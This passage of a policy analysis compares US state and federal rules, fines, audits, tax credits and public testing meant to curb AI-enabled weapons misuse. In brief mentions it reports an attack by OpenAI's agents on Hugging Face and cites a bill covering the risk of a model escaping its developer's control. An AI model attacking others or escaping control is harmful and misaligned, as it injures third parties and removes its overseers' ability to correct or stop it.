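New York gives its regulator more authority and resources than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting requirements, and that developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also charges large developers for the cost of running the system.

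Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. An early draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give enough auditors time to enter the business, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

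### Whether the penalties could change a decision

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. At that rate, it earns $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 24 minutes. A developer with $500 million of annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours. The maximum European fine for Anthropic would be about $1.95 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

Whether such fines work depends on how much a developer gains by breaking the rule. A $1 million penalty is enough to make a company publish a document or report an incident, which costs little, but not to make it accept a long delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, or about $62 million a week, a three-hour delay would cost the company more than $1 million.

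In the earlier game between two developers, a firm gained $200 million a year by dropping a classifier. If it expected to be fined half the time, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. The maximum fine in New York or Illinois is less than a hundredth of that, unless a court counted one lapse as many violations. A European fine of $1.95 billion would deter a developer of Anthropic's size if it expected to pay the fine at least about one time in ten.

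Legislators in California and New York had considered higher penalties. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones before the state cut them. Even $30 million would be about four hours of Anthropic's revenue, so the cuts mattered more for smaller companies.

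A developer that breaks the law could face consequences beyond the fine. After an attack, victims could use the violation as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit. They could not sue for the violation itself in Illinois or New York, where only the attorney general can enforce the penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law does not ban private suits as explicitly, and that it lets safety staff sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger. Since those employees may be the only people who know that a safeguard is off, managers could worry more about disclosure than about the fine.

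### How a California audit may reduce liability

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to hire an auditor. The incentive to hire one comes from a clause in SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's guide to the laws says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

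Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, and a jury would find the developer careless 50% of the time without an audit and 30% of the time with a good one. The audit lowers the developer's expected damages from $50 million a year to $30 million, so it is worth buying for less than $20 million a year.

That protection can weaken the incentive to take precautions that auditors don't check. If another safeguard would halve the chance of an attack, it would save the unaudited developer $25 million a year but the audited one only $15 million. At a price of $20 million, only the unaudited developer would buy it. The audit therefore needs to improve safety enough elsewhere to make up for this.

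A full safe harbour would remove a developer's financial incentive to do more than certification requires. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that gave a developer immunity from civil suits if a private body had certified its model. In the final law, a developer keeps part of its liability, and victims may be able to use a critical audit against it. AB 1405 requires audit reports to describe deficiencies and how to correct them, which could discourage a careless developer from commissioning an audit.

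### The federal position

As of December 2026, no federal law required developers to test their models for CBRN misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department since 2024. President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for inspection, but compliance is voluntary, according to Semafor.

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons. They warned that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on many questions. Their call, like developers' other calls for regulation, may have been intended to burden rivals as well as to prevent attacks.

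Senators then discussed a bill that would have gone further than the state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. They also discussed giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models and barring states from enforcing their own laws against some of the same risks. Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September.

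That month Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, which include safety checks by internal and external auditors, as largely voluntary. A company that stopped complying would risk criticism but no fine, so the two developers in the game would still have a reason to defect under the accord.

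Anthropic has drafted a bill that would allow the government to stop the release of an AI model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind the bill covers only companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered company and its models. The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion.

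That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which all three state laws cover. The omission could matter because, in the Amazon trial of attack planning, the model gave novices material uplift only on radiological plans. The wording also leaves unclear how likely a disaster must be. If a model added a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, it would add $1 billion a year of expected harm at $10 million a life, but a judge might not consider such an unlikely event a near-term risk.

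The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One national standard would save companies duplicated work, but Illinois could lose some of its protection if Congress adopted only this threshold for blocking models and a weaker audit system.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could take effect sooner than a judge's ruling, but it would also be easier to misuse against a company the administration disliked. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Representative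 Ted Lieu plans a bill requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Neither measure would help once users had downloaded an open-weight model, so the tests would have to come before release.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not endorsed her changes.

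A bill with every Democrat's support would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones, so those votes may be hard to get.

### Objections to testing and audits

A test written into a statute can quickly go out of date. Laboratory trials with volunteers take months, and a developer may release a newer model before the results are in. The state laws avoid this by letting developers choose and update their tests, but that gives the companies control over the standard. A regulator could instead specify what tests must measure, such as whether novices do much better with the model than without it, and revise the approved tests every few months.

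The thresholds can also become outdated. Computing power reflects a model's size and training, but is a poor measure of its knowledge of biology. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations may become dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, although it can't make them itself.

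Auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that the industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under SB 813, a developer may pay an approved auditor market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still be lenient. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or assigning someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the past 12 months.

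Staying independent is also expensive for AI evaluators because testing uses so much computing power. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR was biased, but a public fund for testing would remove evaluators' dependence on developers for computing credits.

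An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' accuracy depends heavily on how they are hired and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way. But measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so rechecking would be less reliable.

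BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill would not ensure that approved auditors were competent. It also considered a separate Californian system premature and preferred international standards. The shortage of experts is a real problem, since many of them work for developers. Waiting for the market to mature may not end the shortage, because few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire one.

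Established developers may gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also gives them a reason to stay just below it. Because a small company can also release a dangerous model, a threshold based on what the model can do would target the risk better. However, a company might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied.

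Releasing a model's weights does not by itself exempt it from these laws. SB 53 applies when a developer makes a large model available for others to use, change or copy, and the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. According to Crowell & Moring, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, including foreign companies. But it would be hard to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no American property. Governments could pressure cloud companies and websites that distribute its model, but they could not retrieve copies from users. A domestic rule would still protect the public from attackers who find foreign models less capable or harder to run.

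Testing can also delay useful research. Suppose a month of tests lets a developer halve the $1 billion of harm its model is expected to do in a year. That saves $500 million, but the month's delay costs more than that if the model is worth more than $6 billion a year to its users and the public. This is a reason to run tests during training, and to stage releases so that trusted laboratories get early access. A longer delay is easier to justify for open-weight models, because their developers can't add safeguards later.

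### Whether rules have changed what developers do

There is little evidence so far, partly because most of the American rules are new. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore required little new from the leading companies, although it also covers large developers that had disclosed less.

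In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, separate from its voluntary safety policy. This was a change in conduct, but mainly in what the company documents, and no published figures show that it spent more on safeguards as a result. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. SB 53 was in force by then but did not require the company to keep the pledge.

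Direct government pressure may have had more effect. By the time Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in July 2026, it had agreed to work more closely with American officials on pre-release testing. That agreement involved only one company, so it is weak evidence of how the industry would respond to a general law.

The Illinois audits should produce better evidence starting in 2028, since auditors will report where each large developer departed from its framework. Even then, researchers will struggle to separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes, because nearly every leading developer offers its models in Illinois and there will be no similar group of developers that the law doesn't cover to compare them with.

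## Subsidies, taxes and public provision

A government can subsidize a safeguard, tax models that lack it, or pay for protection itself, instead of ordering developers to adopt the safeguard.

### The smallest subsidy that works

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million. It would be worth $150 million to the developer, in lower damages and fewer lost customers, and $1 billion to society as a whole. The developer would lose $50 million by buying it, so it doesn't. Any subsidy above $50 million would make the safeguard profitable for the developer, and society would gain $800 million after subtracting the safeguard's cost.

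A penalty of more than $50 million for going without the safeguard would have the same effect, provided the developer could pay it. A start-up that any disaster would bankrupt may value the safeguard at close to nothing, however high the damages it could face. A subsidy of just over $200 million would still lead it to adopt the safeguard.

The drawback of a subsidy is that governments can't see what a safeguard is worth to a developer. If it were worth $250 million, the developer would have bought it without help, and the subsidy would add no safety. Suppose a government pays $60 million to each of five developers, four of which would have bought the safeguard anyway. It spends $300 million to get one more safeguard, which is worthwhile if that safeguard avoids $1 billion of harm but not if it avoids $250 million. Subsidies also increase the profit from releasing a dangerous model, which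 penalties would reduce.

### Tax credits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with sensitive parts removed) and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

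A 25% credit on the $200 million safeguard would be worth $50 million, which would leave the developer in the example exactly indifferent. But the credit might be worth much less. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the same proposal with an imaginary company that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The 25% rate gives $10 million, which Haykel treats as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption saves the company $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill. On the $200 million safeguard, an exemption would save only $10.5 million, too little to change the developer's decision.

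The baseline also needs improvement. Haykel applies the 25% to all $40 million, so a company that had spent $39 million the year before would earn $10 million by spending $1 million more. America's general research credit avoids this by paying 11.1% to 15.8% of only the spending above a historical benchmark, according to *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. But any benchmark based on spending penalises a developer that finds a cheaper way to do the same work.

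The proposed tax credit is poorly targeted at CBRN misuse because its eight research areas include fairness, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so a developer could claim the whole credit without spending anything on preventing CBRN misuse. The credit would probably not cover the losses that most discourage strict safeguards, such as lost customers and delayed releases, because these are not research spending. A loss-making developer has no tax bill to reduce, although Haykel suggests that the government could pay it the credit in cash or let it sell the credit to another company.

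In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a similar credit, incentives for customers, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That ratio doesn't show how much harm another dollar of safety spending would prevent.

Proponents of a tax credit for AI safety research model it on the American credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases so rare that the drugs would otherwise be unprofitable. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the decades after Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983. The act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition, so the credit was only partly responsible. Also, drug companies have to show regulators that their products work, but there is no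 agreed test for whether safety research has succeeded.

Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, of perhaps 10%, for using AI services that meet a safety standard. This would give customers a reason to prefer services with safeguards that protect strangers. Car buyers already had a reason to want the seat belt that Volvo introduced in 1959, Arbel's opening example, because it protected them. The credit could also influence foreign developers that want American customers.

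However, the discount would be expensive. If all of Anthropic's customers qualified, a discount of 10% on the company's $65 billion annualised revenue would cost taxpayers $6.5 billion a year, mostly for models that already have classifiers. By comparison, the full package of safeguards in the expert forecasts was worth roughly $8.5 billion a year. The discount would also not influence attackers, who would use whichever model helped them.

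### Cheaper computing

Computing power is a large cost for developers, so a government could subsidise that instead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when developers in a race get cheaper computing. Each developer divides its computing between performance, *X*<sub>p</sub>, and safety, *X*<sub>s</sub>. Performance is *p* = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and safety is

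*s* = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>*p*<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system grows more powerful.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*<sup>α−θβ</sup>. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling both kinds of computing lowers that chance to 8.5% if θ is 0.5, but raises it to about 14% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that making computing cheaper for a group of identical developers improves safety only when θ is less than α/β. When θ is greater, a tax on computing would improve safety.

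A modest subsidy for one developer can also backfire, even if that developer is somewhat more cautious than its rival, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up. A very large subsidy works in the model because once rivals can't compete, the favoured developer no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap computing on safety. Jensen and colleagues found these results numerically for the cases they tried and did not prove them in general. The results also assume that the prize for winning is fixed.

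A newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn supports part of this. In their model, giving developers more resources can improve safety if only a few are competing (summarised in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Neither result fully applies to CBRN misuse, because attackers could still use the AI models that beaten rivals had already released.

A government could allow developers to use the cheap computing only for safety, but a developer could then spend less of its own money on safety. If it already spends $100 million a year on computing for classifiers and tests, and receives $50 million of free computing for those purposes, it can move $50 million of its own money to training a more powerful model. To prevent this, the government would have to require the developer to maintain its own safety spending. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts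 in which a developer accepts a safety standard in return for a discount.

### Grants, prizes and honours

A grant pays for research whether or not it succeeds, while a prize pays only for a result. Both suit safeguards that rivals can copy. In the earlier example of a method that costs $100 million to develop and saves each developer $40 million, a $60 million prize would cover the inventor's shortfall. The winner would have to publish the method to receive it. If the research had an even chance of success, the prize would have to be $160 million. A prize also needs a target that judges can measure, and it does not pay for running the safeguard afterwards.

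Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and preference in government contracts for developers with good records. The medal would cost almost nothing. It is modeled on the Baldrige award for quality in business. One government-commissioned study estimated that award's benefits at 820 times its costs, but most of the gains came from companies improving their own operations. The study is therefore weak evidence that a medal would make a developer spend heavily to protect strangers.

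### Taxing the risk

In theory, a tax could solve the whole problem. If a developer paid a yearly tax equal to the expected harm from its model, *p*(*x*)*L*, its total cost would be *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the same sum that society wants to minimise. As with the fees for state insurance, the developer would pay before any disaster, so it could not escape the tax by going bankrupt afterwards.

But officials would have to know *p*(*x*). For the $1 trillion disaster, the table shows the cost of care plus the tax in billions of dollars, with the developer's cheapest choice in bold.

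| Spending on care | Tax based on the true risk | Officials put the risk at a tenth of its true size | Officials put the risk at ten times its true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | **0.6** | 50.1 |
| 1 | **3** | 1.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.1 | **15** |

If the estimate used to set the tax is correct, the developer spends $1 billion, the best amount for society. It spends only $100 million if the estimate is ten times too low and $5 billion if it is ten times too high, though an overestimate that large might lead the developer to withdraw a useful model instead. Experts' estimates of outbreak risk differed by far more than a factor of ten, and those were for the whole world, whereas setting a tax requires an estimate for each model and each safeguard.

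Officials could set a cruder tax with less information. In the game between two developers, each gained $200 million a year by dropping its classifier, so a tax of slightly more than that on any model without one would make both keep it. Officials would need to know only that the classifier was worth its cost and roughly how much a developer gained by dropping it. Such a tax would be close to a legal requirement backed by a fine. A tax on computing power would be even easier to collect, but it would not reward developers for taking care.

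Under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal, the government would take back tax benefits after a safety failure, so it would not have to estimate the risk beforehand. But it would recover little, since a developer that had received a $50 million credit could lose only that amount after a disaster that did $1 trillion of harm. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of their article, describes a stronger part of the plan, a surcharge for preventable risks that would fund independent safety research. Developers could respond by moving to another country.

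Taxes and rewards can both do harm if governments set them badly. Han and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021) models a race in which careful developers can slow down careless ones or help other careful ones go faster. Either approach can make the race safer or backfire. Jensen and colleagues conclude from that work that taxes, unlike rewards, can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

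### Public testing

Governments can also test models themselves. This is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the United States and of the AI Security Institute in Britain.

| Institute or proposal | Yearly amount | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, regular budget | $10 million | Enacted |
| CAISI, including half of a two-year loan | About $15 million | Available |
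| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee |
| CAISI, president's request for 2027 | $28 million | Requested |
| CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Roughly $60 million to $90 million | In operation |

CAISI's regular budget is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the official wording, "up to $10,000,000", out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. The British figure is inferred from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff. The lower end of the range excludes CAISI's loan.

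These sums are small. If one thorough evaluation cost $10 million, $15 million would pay for one and a half. Anthropic earns that much in about two hours. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more at private companies.

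The larger request for 2027 would pay for testing related to chemical and biological threats, among other work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) does not mention nuclear or radiological threats in its description of the request. The same request would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

More money would not give CAISI power over developers. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI credit the British institute in their documents with finding several weaknesses in their models, but they credit CAISI with none. The British institute can't compel developers either, so its larger staff and closer ties to the rest of government may explain the difference.

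Industry also funds shared research. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million from developers and philanthropists. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million to the British biosecurity lab, but part of it will pay for medical research.

Public testing has its clearest advantage where governments hold secrets. A developer can't legally buy classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, so it can't write a good test of whether its model reveals any. Officials with clearances can write the questions, run the test on a secure computer and give the developer only the result. They can also help the developer build a filter, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did with Anthropic. Once officials have written a test, using it on another developer's model costs little. They could do the same with secret knowledge of chemical weapons.

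### Defences against any attack

Some defences work even if every safeguard on every model fails. Laboratories that look for new viruses in sewage or hospital samples can detect an outbreak early, and stocks of masks and other protective equipment can slow its spread. These defences help whether an attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI, and also help against natural epidemics. Each developer would get at most a tiny part of the benefit, so governments have to pay for most of these defences.

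These defences also reduce the value of safeguards. If they halved the harm from any epidemic, the safeguards in the expert forecasts, which cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, would avoid $4.25 billion of expected harm a year instead of $8.5 billion. The defences would be worth $6.25 billion a year without the safeguards and $2 billion with them, plus the harm they avoided in natural epidemics.

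Defences against other weapons are more specialised. A poison can kill within minutes, so nearby hospitals must already stock antidotes. Radiation detectors help only where someone has installed them. Guarding nuclear material prevents an attack no matter what advice the attacker has received.

### Relabelled spending, rich firms and displaced effort

A developer could claim a credit for work it was already doing, such as protecting its model weights from theft, by calling it safety research. Arbel replies that it would make no sense for developers to risk their reputations by diverting a modest subsidy to building more powerful models, because they already have every reason to invest in those. But a developer could relabel existing work and claim the credit without diverting any money. USC Schaeffer Center's *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation* reviews the evidence on research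 tax breaks and finds that they raise reported spending much more than they raise innovation. Relabelling could explain that difference, but so could companies funding less promising projects. Paying for results that outsiders can check, such as a better score in an independent test, would make relabelling harder.

Critics also ask why taxpayers should help some of the world's richest companies. Arbel answers that the orphan drug credit went to rich companies too, and that it changed what they worked on. He adds that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% to 2%. He is right that subsidies can change what rich companies do, since even a rich developer will reject a safeguard that loses it $50 million. But this doesn't show that taxpayers should pay, because a tax or a legal duty can produce the same safeguard and leave the cost with the developer and its customers.

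Public money can also displace private effort. If a developer planned $20 million of tests and the government then carries out $15 million of the same tests, the developer can cut its own budget to $5 million. The total amount of testing stays the same, although more of it is independent. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of safety rules. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for businesses that adapt an AI model, the model's developer may do less safety work and rely on those businesses instead, so overall safety falls.

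Public spending on disease surveillance and protective equipment is less likely to displace a developer's spending on preventing the worst disasters than its spending on preventing smaller attacks. A developer with $50 billion would lose everything in an epidemic that did $1 trillion of harm, and would still lose everything if public defences cut the harm to $500 billion, so its incentive to take care would stay the same. If an attack were small enough that the developer could pay for all the harm, better defences would lower the damages it expected to pay and weaken that incentive.

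### Enacted measures and proposals

Congress has enacted general tax relief for research, but none specifically for preventing AI misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to include its proposed tax credit in that year's budget law, Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported. The law passed in July without the credit. It did permanently allow companies to deduct domestic research spending immediately, according to the Joint Economic Committee. The deduction covers research that makes models more powerful as well as research that makes them safer.

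The customer credit, the safety medal, the surcharge and the tax on expected harm exist only as proposals. Four senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would create prize competitions for AI and require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and radiological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. It has not become law. A separate bill to make a national pool of computing for AI researchers permanent was still in committee in January 2026, ten months after its introduction, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

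Public testing is further along, since both institutes already have staff and money. CAISI's 2027 budget was still unsettled on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was a committee draft. New York has enacted an alternative to taxpayers' money, a charge on large developers.
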